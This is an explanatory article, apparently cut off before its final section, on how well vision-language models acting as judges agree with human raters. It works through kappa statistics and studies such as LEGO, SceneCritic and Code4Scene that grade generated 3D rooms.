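# Vision-language models as judges: locating what is in a scene and agreeing with human raters

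## What is a vision-language judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A VLM judge is a VLM prompted or trained to grade another system's output, such as a picture made from a written prompt, an answer to a question about a photograph, or a furnished 3D room built from a description (a task called text-guided 3D scene synthesis). Some papers call this VLM-as-a-judge or MLLM-as-a-judge, where MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.

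Developers use these grades to rank competing systems. They also use judges as reward models, where the grades become the training signal for another model. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, warn that an unreliable judge can produce misleading rankings and reinforce bad behaviour during training. In both uses, a grade is useful to the extent that a person looking at the same room or picture would have given a similar one.

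### One verdict, three steps

Suppose a program has built a room from a description that includes "a blue chair placed next to a black desk", an example from *Apples on the Table?* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The judge receives the description, one or more rendered images of the room, and grading instructions. It returns a verdict (pass or fail, or a number) and usually a short justification.

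To assess the chair and the desk correctly, the judge has to find both objects in the image, identify the colour of each, and determine whether they are next to each other. Finding the part of an image or scene that a phrase refers to is called localisation, or grounding, and the other two steps depend on it. If the judge mistakes a stool for the chair, even accurate readings of the stool's colour and its distance from the desk are useless. If the room has three chairs, the judge must identify the blue one before it can assess whether the chair and desk are next to each other.

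Errors also accumulate, because checking the phrase takes five readings: two locations, two colours and one relation. If a judge got each one right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. A verdict of "pass" doesn't show whether all five were right, because a judge can misplace the chair and still reach the correct verdict by luck.

A constraint is one checkable requirement in a description, such as "two chairs" or "the lamp is on the desk". The 130 descriptions that Kang and colleagues collected contain 1,250 constraints, an average of 9.6 each. A judge can be compared with people on each constraint separately, which is called partial agreement, or on whether the scene meets every constraint in its description, which is called holistic agreement. The holistic standard is much stricter. A judge that is right on 95% of constraints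 will pass a scene that meets all ten of its constraints only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous words rather than from the judge. "Next to" has no agreed distance. "Left" depends on the viewpoint, so Kang and colleagues had their annotators include the viewpoint in the description ("facing the fridge").

### Four ways to ask

The usual judging formats come from work on text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described three of these formats for language models that grade chatbot answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and researchers later applied all three to images.

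In single-answer scoring, the judge grades each output on its own. It gets the description and the room with the chair, and returns, say, 4 out of 5. This takes only one call to the model per output. But Zheng and colleagues caution that absolute scores may fail to separate outputs of similar quality and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two rooms and chooses which fits the description better, often with a tie as a third option. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The order of presentation can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent result in only 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Their remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count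 a win only if the same answer wins both times. Even with swapping, the comparison is only relative, so one room can still win when the chair is red in both.

Reference-guided grading gives the judge a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each asked in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem independently and was then shown its solution as a reference. This format suits scenes less well, because many different rooms could satisfy the same description and a picture of one is little guide to how the others should look. Khan and colleagues likewise note that good references are often unavailable for open-ended tasks.

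In the remaining format, the checklist, the judge works through the requirements one at a time (is there a chair, is it blue, is there a black desk, are they adjacent) before giving an overall verdict. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a checklist with a general rubric and with a plain request for an overall grade, on tasks that span text, images, video and audio. When Gemini-1.5-Pro graded answers about such material on a five-point scale, it agreed exactly with people 37% of the time with the plain request, 40% with the rubric and 55% with the checklist. Gemini-1.5-Pro had also drafted the checklists from which people made the final selection, which may have helped it. A checklist does not always improve agreement. On a different task, choosing between two generated outputs, GPT-4o matched people 53% of the time with the plain request and 30% with the checklist.

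Khan and colleagues tested four recent models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B) by perturbation, which means putting deliberate errors into good outputs and checking whether the verdict changed. Pairwise comparison was the most reliable format and single-answer scoring the least, both for answers about images and for generated images. The margin should be read cautiously, because the two outputs in each pair differed in little besides the added error, whereas two rooms built by different programs differ in many ways.

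### What judges replaced

Automatic judges are used partly to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and add that a model can supply an explanation with every grade. In *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin spent about $150 on GPT-4V in a study of 9,818 text-image pairs, or about 1.5 cents per pair.

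Cheaper automatic measures already existed. For text, BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference answer, but *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that such measures often correlate weakly with human preferences. For images, the common choice was CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are close together when the image and text match. CLIPScore measures how close the two lists are.

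CLIP gives one similarity score for the whole image and the whole text. "A blue chair next to a black desk" and "a black chair next to a blue desk" contain the same words but describe different scenes, and a similarity of 27 does not show which requirement failed. CLIP also cuts its text off at 77 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is too short for many room descriptions. When Kang and colleagues counted a room as correct if its CLIPScore exceeded 20, the verdicts agreed with people's no better than chance, both for whole descriptions and for single constraints. VLM judges can take in the whole description and answer a question about one part of it, but in the same test their agreement with people on whole descriptions was also close to chance.

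### An early benchmark: good at pairs, poor at scores

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the first large test of how well such judges match people. They took 4,414 images with instructions from 14 existing datasets, including ones for captions, charts, mathematics and text in images, and had six models write about 17,000 responses. Six of the paper's authors provided the human judgments. Eleven models acted as judges in three tasks: scoring one response from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two, and ranking a batch of responses.

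GPT-4V agreed with people more than the other models did. It picked the same winner as people in 77% of pairs without ties, and in 64% when ties were allowed. Its scoring was weaker, with a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the human scores, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Gemini-Pro-Vision's correlation was 0.30. In batch ranking, the distance between GPT-4V's order and the human order averaged 0.36, where 0 means identical. GPT-4V was also less consistent when ranking batches than when comparing pairs. Over six repetitions, it gave the same answer more than half the time for 68% of pairs but only 42% of batches.

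Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM agreed weakly with people partly because they gave most responses a score of about 4, and Gemini seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Scores this similar do little to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

All of these models were superseded long ago, but the benchmark is still used. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses only the pairwise part, which has 7,756 samples. That is reasonable for a study of comparisons, but it means that results on this benchmark may come from the task on which judges did best in 2024.

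The headline contrast, however, sets a percentage of matching pairs against a correlation coefficient. These are different kinds of number, so 77% and 0.49 can't be compared directly. Even comparing two percentages can mislead, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A fair comparison needs a measure that takes guessing into account.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual one. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

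kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items that people pass times the share that the judge passes, plus the same product for fails. It is the agreement expected if people and the judge kept their own pass rates but assigned passes independently of each other. Kappa is 1 when the two always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

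The correction matters a great deal. Suppose people and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 rooms and agree on 90 of them. Here are three ways this can happen.

| | Both pass | Only people pass | Only the judge passes | Both fail | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People pass 90, judge passes all 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| People and judge both pass 90 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
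| People and judge both pass 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The judge that passes everything can do so without looking at any images. It agrees with people on 90 of the 100 rooms because 90 are good, but chance agreement is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so its kappa is 0. If the judge and people each pass 90 rooms and disagree on 10, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.50, and the same number of disagreements gives a kappa of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Bland gives a similar example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, in which an observer who always answers "no" agrees with a colleague 80% of the time and has a kappa of zero.

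Kappa is less precise when the sample is small or when most of the items fall in one category. With 100 rooms, the approximate formula Bland gives produces a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 for the kappa of 0.44, and about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80.

When people pass exactly half the items, kappa takes a simpler form. Call the share of truly good items that the judge passes its sensitivity, and the share of truly bad items that it fails its specificity, with people's verdicts as the truth. Since good and bad items are equally common, observed agreement is the average of the two, (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. Chance agreement is one half whatever the judge does: if the judge passes a share m of all items, chance agreement is 0.5 × m + 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.5. Put both into the formula and

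kappa = ((sensitivity + specificity) / 2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

In the balanced example above, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.90 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its kappa is 0. Kang and colleagues' main test set is also balanced, with 130 rooms that match their descriptions and 130 that annotators deliberately made to violate them. Their holistic kappas can therefore be read as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

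The standard complaint against kappa is that it depends on the share of items that are good, even when the judge doesn't change. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a kappa of 0.80 if people pass half the rooms, 0.59 if they pass 90% and 0.24 if they pass 98%, although observed agreement is 90% in all three cases. Bland reports that this "causes grief for a lot of users", and it makes kappas from two studies hard to compare unless the pass rates are similar. Raw agreement is not necessarily better, because when people pass 98% of the rooms, a judge that passes everything agrees with them more often than the judge with 90% agreement. It is sensible to publish the four counts, or at least the sensitivity and specificity, alongside the kappa.

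### Scores, several raters, and verbal labels

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits pass/fail ratings, but on a five-point scale a disagreement between 4 and 5 matters far less than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the gap between the two scores. With the common quadratic weights, a one-point gap has a weight of 1 and a four-point gap has a weight of 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed weighted disagreement to that expected by chance.

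Cohen's kappa also assumes two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. In Bland's example, ten analysts sorted 40 statements from recorded family discussions into three categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters and for categories or scores, and it can be calculated when some ratings are missing, which is common when people do the rating. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, collected one to three sets of labels for each of 100 Montreal street scenes and used alpha to measure agreement among the human annotators.

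Most papers interpret kappa using the labels from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch chose these labels to describe the results of one worked example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They also called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but later papers repeat that caveat less often than the labels.

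On McHugh's scale, summarised in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 is only moderate, and "strong" starts at 0.80. McHugh argues that it is misleading to call 61% agreement substantial in a clinical laboratory, because 40% of the results might be wrong. As summarised, this argument confuses kappa with percentage agreement, since a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 80% agreement on balanced items. But the worry is fair, because what counts as good enough depends on what happens after a wrong verdict, as Bland also says. A judge that screens out hopeless rooms before a person looks at the rest does not need as high a kappa as one whose verdicts go straight into training.

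### The human ceiling

Agreement between human raters on the same items, often called the human ceiling, is a better standard for a judge than a verbal label. If two careful people agree on only 70% of rooms, it makes little sense to fault a judge for agreeing with each of them on 70%.

The best-known example comes from text, where Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on chatbot answers from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 85%. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%.

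A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, because two raters each bring their own errors and quirks to the comparison, whereas a judge that tracks the majority view brings fewer. Suppose each rater independently gives the majority answer with probability 0.894. Two raters then agree 81% of the time, and a judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with a random rater 89% of the time. On this rough model, GPT-4's 85% is above the level of a typical rater but below the best possible. "Human-level agreement" therefore leaves room for improvement, and calling the rate of agreement between humans a "ceiling" is a little too strong.

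Mushkani's study of street scenes shows why a model's agreement with people should be reported beside people's agreement with one another. Twelve residents and seven models (among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) labelled the scenes along 30 dimensions, from visible features to overall impressions. The models tended to agree more with the residents on dimensions where the residents agreed more with one another. The models were labelling scenes rather than grading another system's output, but the same comparison is useful for judges. A judge that disagrees with a person about whether a chair is blue has probably made a mistake, whereas if they disagree about whether it is "next to" the desk, they may simply be using the phrase differently. A second human rater is needed to help distinguish these cases.

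### Why a good correlation can hide poor agreement

Many papers report correlations instead of kappa, but a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's scores without ever matching them. For example, if people score four rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but kappa is −0.23.

Something similar happens in real data. Pu and colleagues averaged the scores of five judges (GPT-4o, LearnLM-1.5-Pro and three Gemini models) on generated images, video and audio. When the judges were simply asked for an overall grade, the averaged score correlated better with human scores than any single judge's did, at 0.49, but had the lowest exact agreement, at 25%. Averaging probably smooths out the errors of individual judges while pulling the grades towards the middle of the scale.

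Correcting for chance also makes the comparison between pairs and scores fairer. Given the same plain request, on answers about images and other material, GPT-4o matched people on 61% of pairs with ties allowed and on 38% of five-point scores. If guesses were spread evenly across the options, they would match people 33% of the time on pairs and 20% on scores. Adjusting for this in the manner of kappa gives 0.42 for pairs and 0.23 for scores. Agreement is still higher on pairs, so the advantage is not simply due to having fewer options.

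The clearest example is Yang and Lin's 2024 study of image retrieval, where the task was to find pictures to illustrate sections of Wikipedia articles. Sixteen retrieval systems had submitted ranked lists of images for 74 sections, and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had labelled the images non-relevant, related or relevant. Yang and Lin had GPT-4V, two versions of LLaVA and CLIPScore rate the same pairs of text and image, converted the ratings into the same three labels, and compared them with the assessors' labels in two ways.

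In one comparison, Yang and Lin ranked the sixteen systems once by the human labels and once by each model's labels, and measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On a standard measure of the top ten results, tau was 0.40 for GPT-4V and 0.20 for CLIPScore. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so, if there were no ties, GPT-4V's labels put 84 pairs in the same order as the human labels and 36 in the opposite order.

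The other comparison was label by label. In the published counts, GPT-4V gave 45.0% of the text-image pairs the same label as the assessors did. Chance alone would have produced 40.2% agreement, so GPT-4V's kappa is (0.450 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402), or 0.08. CLIPScore's kappa was −0.096.

Both figures for GPT-4V are correct. A system's rank depends on an average over many images and 74 topics, and mistakes on individual images largely cancel out in that average if they affect all systems alike. Kappa is calculated from agreement on individual images, so the mistakes don't cancel out.

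Yang and Lin converted the ratings into labels crudely. They called a rating non-relevant if it fell below the model's own median, related if it fell in the next quarter, and relevant above that, although the assessors found fewer than one image in ten relevant. But this explains only part of the low agreement. With the same number of each label, GPT-4V could have reached a kappa of 0.68 by putting them on the right images. Its errors were not mostly near misses either, since quadratic weights raise the kappa only to 0.13.

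The tau of 0.40 is also low compared with agreement between people. Yang and Lin cite earlier research in which two sets of human judgments produced rankings with a tau of 0.9, on a related measure where GPT-4V reached 0.5. GPT-4V's errors favored retrieval systems based on CLIP. On average, these systems scored 12% lower than the others by the human labels but 64% higher by GPT-4V's, with each difference given as a share of the midpoint between the two groups' scores. Yang and Lin suggest that GPT-4V may itself rely on CLIP to represent images.

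Which measure matters depends on how the judge will be used. A respectable tau may be enough if the only goal is to rank sixteen systems, provided the errors do not favour one kind of system. Checking whether a particular chair is blue, or rewarding a model for a particular room, requires agreement on single items. Choosing a judge by correlation can even lead to the wrong choice. The larger LLaVA model had a tau of 0.43, slightly higher than GPT-4V's, but its kappa was 0.01 and it had put 86% of the pairs into the middle category.

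## How well do judges agree with people about 3D scenes?

A furnished 3D room is hard to grade from pictures because the description can run to a hundred words, furniture hides other furniture, and some objects take up very little of any image. The most direct evidence on how well judges grade such rooms comes from LEGO, the benchmark that contains Kang and colleagues' 130 descriptions. Hwangbo, Chae and colleagues published the first version of that work, *LEGO-Eval*, in November 2025, and the later version by Kang and colleagues added GPT-5.1 as a judge.

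### The LEGO test

Trained annotators wrote the descriptions and split each one into constraints. The descriptions average 99 words and 2.3 rooms. Hwangbo and colleagues report that about 60% of the constraints concern the floor plan or the placement of objects, and about 40% materials and the choice of objects. The annotators fed each description to Holodeck, a program that builds rooms from text, and edited the resulting file by hand until the scene met every constraint. They reviewed one another's work in two rounds. The 130 violating scenes bring the total to 260 description-scene pairs.

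Each judge saw the scene from four viewpoints and answered three times, and the researchers combined the three answers by vote. A scene passed only if the judge accepted every constraint in its description. The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene kappa | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scene F1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scene precision | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
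| Scene recall | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Constraint kappa | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Constraint F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constraint precision | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Constraint recall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of a judge's "pass" verdicts that are right, recall is another name for sensitivity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All three also apply to "fail" verdicts. GPT-5.1 did no better than the older models, with a holistic kappa of 0.04 and a partial kappa between Gemini's 0.28 and GPT-4.1's 0.35.

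So the judges had some ability to check a single constraint and almost none to decide whether a whole scene was right.

### What a kappa of 0.05 looks like in counts

Gemini's holistic scores have a published precision of 0.76, recall of 0.52 and F1 of 0.38. That precision and recall would normally give an F1 of 0.62. The published figures are consistent if each is the average of two scores, one for "pass" verdicts and one for "fail" verdicts.

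SceneEval's scores in the same results also support this reading. SceneEval uses a fixed list of checks and could not assess 41% of the constraints. When Hwangbo and colleagues counted those as failures, it had an F1 of 0.33, a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.50 and a kappa of 0. An evaluator that fails every scene gets the same scores, because its precision of 0.50, recall of 1 and F1 of 0.67 for "fail" are averaged with zeros for "pass".

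Now suppose that Gemini passed 6 of the 130 matching scenes and none of the 130 violating ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" verdicts | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/130 = 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Fail" verdicts | 130/254 = 0.51 | 130/130 = 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Kappa is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.046 + 1 − 1, which rounds to 0.05. All four published figures match. The same arithmetic is consistent with GPT-4.1 passing 9 matching scenes and 2 violating ones, o4-mini passing 8 and 1, and GPT-5.1 passing 6 and 1.

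These averages treat "pass" and "fail" alike. A judge that passed all 130 matching scenes and 124 of the violating ones would have exactly Gemini's scores. The same scores could therefore come from a judge that accepts nearly everything or one that rejects nearly everything, and a developer would want to know which to expect. Readers can't check this by recounting from the public dataset, because the card for *LEGO-Bench* (Hwangbo, Chae and colleagues, 2025) lists the constraints and the matching scenes but no violating scenes or judge verdicts.

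The constraint-level results show almost conclusively that the judges in LEGO were too strict, rejecting almost every scene, including about 95% of the perfect ones. A scene passes only if the judge accepts every constraint, so if a judge had instead passed 254 of the 260 scenes, it could have rejected constraints in only six. Even if it rejected exactly the right constraints in those six, it would have accepted the broken constraints in the other 124 violating scenes. Its partial kappa could then not exceed about 0.09 unless the six scenes held an unusually large share of the broken constraints, whereas Gemini's was 0.28.

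If the constraint-level scores are averages of the same kind, Gemini's four figures fit a judge that accepted about half of the satisfied constraints and rejected nearly 90% of the broken ones. For o4-mini, the shares are about 60% and 90%. Both sets of figures imply that the violating scenes broke roughly half of their constraints, so the violations were not subtle. GPT-4.1's figures don't fit quite the same share of broken constraints, so these estimates are rough, but all three judges err in the same direction.

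### How errors compound over a description

The partial and holistic results differ mostly because a scene passes the holistic test only if the judge accepts every constraint, so errors compound. With 9.6 constraints per description, a judge that wrongly rejects each satisfied constraint 10% of the time, independently, passes about 36% of perfect scenes (0.9^9.6). At a 30% error rate, it passes about 3%. Passing half of the perfect scenes requires an error rate of 7% per constraint, and passing 90% requires about 1%.

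Real errors are not independent. If they were, fewer than one perfect scene in 130 would pass at Gemini's estimated error rate of one half, whereas the reconstruction gives six. Errors evidently cluster in certain scenes, which is expected when some descriptions have only a few constraints and others have more than twelve. The calculation shows roughly how quickly agreement falls as descriptions get longer, but it shouldn't be used to predict a pass rate.

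Longer descriptions make a judge more likely to fail a perfect scene. Hwangbo and colleagues asked people to describe a photographed room as they would to an image generator, and the descriptions contained 18.2 constraints on average. At that length, a judge that errs on 10% of constraints would pass only about 15% of perfect scenes.

Compounding also makes the judge look more accurate than it is on bad scenes. In a scene with one broken constraint and 8.6 satisfied ones, a judge that never detects the broken one will still fail the scene 60% of the time if it wrongly rejects 10% of the satisfied ones, and 95% of the time if it wrongly rejects 30%. High specificity for whole scenes is therefore weak evidence that the judge detected what was wrong. In one of Hwangbo and colleagues' examples, the description required a flashlight and a laptop to face the same direction. The scene contained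 neither object, but the judge wrongly reported finding both, rated them as facing different directions, and correctly failed the scene.

### What LEGO leaves open

LEGO's labels come from how the annotators built the scenes. No one measured how often people would reach the same verdicts from the four images the judges were given, so we don't know how well a person would score on the test. This matters for small objects. One description asks for two pencils about a metre apart. In an image 1,200 pixels wide that shows eight metres of floor, an 18-centimetre pencil is about 27 pixels long and one pixel thick. A person might miss it too, and some of the judges' apparent disagreement with people comes from a lack of visible evidence.

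The labels do not seem to be the problem. GPT-4.1 reached a holistic kappa of 0.63 on the same scenes when it could look up the scene's data and request close-up views, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly noise. Hwangbo and colleagues attribute the plain judges' failures to misidentifying or missing objects. The four fixed views probably contribute to these failures because they barely show some objects.

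The choice of scenes also limits how well the result generalises. Half of LEGO's scenes are perfect because people corrected them by hand. Programs that build rooms from long descriptions rarely produce a perfect scene, so a judge that rejects nearly everything would have much higher accuracy on their output than on LEGO. It would still be of little use, because it would reject most of the perfect scenes too.

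### Grading the same room twice

*SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is a consistent judge, which it might be even if it disagrees with people. The test used three programs that furnish rooms (Holodeck, LayoutGPT and LayoutVLM), each run with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The rooms included bedrooms, a classroom and a florist's shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the rendered images out of 100 for semantics (whether the objects make sense together), orientation (whether they face sensible ways) and overlap (whether they run into each other).

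Sengupta and colleagues then had it score the same top-down images again under identical conditions. They report each change as a variance, which is the squared difference between the two scores divided by 4. The largest variance, 19.32, was for LayoutGPT with Qwen, whose semantics score rose about 9 points, from 51.1 to 59.9. The overlap score for LayoutVLM with Gemini rose almost as much, from 64.7 to 73.5. The average change across all 18 scores was 3.4 points.

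These scores are averages over rooms, so increases and decreases in individual rooms partly cancel. The typical change for a single room was therefore at least as large as the change in the average, and probably a good deal larger.

Changing the viewpoint moved the scores more than repeating the scoring from the same view did. The largest change was about 19 points (a variance of 88.27), when Holodeck with Qwen scored 60.6 for orientation from above and 41.8 from the left, although the furniture had not moved. Over all three side views, the average change from the top view was 4.9 points. Repeating the scoring already produces a change of 3.4 points, so a good part of the apparent effect of viewpoint is noise.

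Sengupta and colleagues argue that the left and right views mirror each other and should receive similar scores. This seems too demanding, because a wardrobe can hide a chair from one side and not the other, and careful people who each saw only one view might also give different scores. Grading the same image repeatedly is a cleaner test of the judge because nothing in the image changes.

The noise matters because the six combinations have similar scores. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages over the three criteria:

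| Program and model | Top | Top, repeated | Left | Right | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutGPT, Gemini | 59.9 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 59.8 |
| Holodeck, Gemini | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Holodeck, Qwen | 59.5 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| LayoutGPT, Qwen | 59.0 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| LayoutVLM, Qwen | 55.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| LayoutVLM, Gemini | 55.3 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 58.9 |

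LayoutGPT with Gemini ranks first when scenes are viewed from above and last when they are viewed from the left. Four different combinations rank first across the five gradings. Scores in the first column span less than 5 points, about half the largest change when the grading was repeated without changes.

Other judges may be more consistent. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) repeated its grading three times on 15 scenes with Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B and found only small variations. Each of its scores is the mean of the two judges over all 15 scenes, which removes some of the noise. But Sengupta and colleagues also averaged over rooms, so averaging probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by failing every room.

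### Sixteen annotators

Sengupta and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people. Sixteen annotators were shown pairs of easy rooms and pairs of complex ones, and chose the better room in each pair for semantics, orientation and overlap. Gemini's scores favoured the same room as the majority of annotators in 58.82% of the easy comparisons and 47.06% of the complex ones. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers' own rule-based evaluator, which uses the layout and no images, matched the majority in 94.44% of the easy comparisons and 83.33% of the complex ones.

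The percentages are given to more decimals than the data support, since each level of difficulty has only 18 comparisons (six pairs from four methods, each judged on three criteria). The rule-based evaluator matched the majority in 17 of the 18 easy comparisons and 15 of the 18 complex ones. Gemini matched it in 8 of 17 complex comparisons, with one tie left out. Its reported 58.82% on the easy ones would require 10 of 17, but the appendix lists 8 agreements, 7 disagreements and 3 ties, which makes 53% with the ties left out. The text also reports 100% agreement on overlap for the rule-based evaluator, but the appendix shows one disagreement.

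With 17 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval around 47% runs from about 26% to 69%. The comparisons also depend on one another, since one inflated score can make several of them wrong. In the easy rooms, for example, Gemini gave LayoutGPT 100 and Holodeck 25, but at least 14 of the 16 annotators preferred Holodeck on every criterion.

The annotators were sometimes divided, for instance 9–7 in one comparison on semantics, but Gemini agreed poorly with them even with the close calls left out. In the 26 comparisons where at least 14 of the 16 annotators agreed, Gemini rated three as ties and matched the annotators in 11 of the other 23, while the rule-based evaluator matched them in 25 of the 26. Gemini also did no better on the complex rooms, although people agreed with one another more on those (Fleiss' kappa of 0.59 to 0.72, depending on the criterion) than on the easy ones (0.30 to 0.46).

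The paper reports agreement between annotators as 81.60% for easy rooms and 91.32% for complex ones. These figures are the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, which is higher than the rate at which two annotators agree with each other. For example, if 16 annotators split 13–3, 81% side with the majority, but two annotators picked at random agree only 67.5% of the time.

Another limitation is that the annotators compared rooms side by side, whereas Gemini scored each method's rooms separately and the researchers compared the scores. Khan and colleagues found that single-answer scoring is the least reliable way to use a judge, so Gemini might have done better if it had seen both rooms together. The study is good evidence against ranking rooms by separately assigned scores, but weaker evidence about what the model can see.

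### Newer tests

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The studies of late 2026 test other scenes, often with easier questions, so none of them is a rerun of LEGO. *LEGO-Anything* (2026) has an unrelated benchmark, also called LEGO-Bench, for rebuilding a 3D scene from a single image. It uses GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 as judges but checks them against measurements computed from the scene, so it does not report how well they agree with people.

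Two of the newer studies concern generated views and video. *SceneMemBench* (2026) tests whether models that generate explorable video keep a place looking the same when the viewer returns to it. A Gemini judge matched the annotators' consensus on 193 of 240 pairs (80%) for whether the subject stayed the same, 185 of 240 (77%) for appearance and 177 of 232 (76%) for geometry. Agreement was lower on some tasks where the second view came from a new position, which also requires the judge to match surfaces between the views. *MindView* (2026) had three experts and a VLM judge rank four image generators on 210 samples. All three experts and the judge produced the same order on 194 of them (92%). But the judge gave every generator a lower spatial score than the experts did. GPT-Image-2, for example, received 50.2 from the judge and 63.3 from the experts.

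Work on furnished rooms often compares people and judges only on each method's average score, which is a far less demanding test than the LEGO test. In *Global-Local Monte Carlo Tree Search in Vision-Language Models* (2026), six graduate students ranked the rooms that five methods produced from 120 descriptions. The paper reports a strong correlation between the students' scores and those of its VLM judge. But the students put Holodeck at 61.1 and LayoutVLM at 48.9, while the judge gave them 62.3 and 61.2. The sizes of these gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the students' scores come from ranks and the judge's from ratings. The order of the methods is comparable, and it differs too, since the judge placed a third method, DirectLayout, above Holodeck and the students placed it slightly below. *ScenePilot* (2026) compares averages for only three methods and warns that the correlations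 are not statistically conclusive.

The newer study most similar to LEGO has a much better result. In *Code4Scene*, Ye, Mantri and colleagues (2026) test AI agents that write code to build scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine. Their evaluator finds the objects that a requirement mentions and renders clear images of them, rather than relying on a few fixed views, then asks a VLM to judge. On pairs of scenes where the human annotators agreed, this judge made the same choice 86.90% of the time. It agreed with individual annotators 79.37% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 80.95% of the time, so on this task the judge agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

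We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from better images, because the judge and the evidence it sees both differ from LEGO's. The task differs too. A judge choosing the better of two scenes can make mistakes on individual requirements and still pick the right scene. Ye and colleagues' descriptions contain 58 checkable requirements on average and up to 92. If a scene had to meet all 58, a judge that wrongly rejected 1% of them would pass only 56% of perfect scenes. Code4Scene avoids this by giving partial credit, and it bases 60% of a new scene's score on an overall impression from overview images.

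## Which visual errors do judges miss?

Kang and colleagues manually reviewed the mistakes GPT-4.1 made when judging furnished rooms. They drew 100 of LEGO's description-scene pairs at random, 50 matching and 50 violating, and sorted every wrong verdict on a constraint into one of three types.

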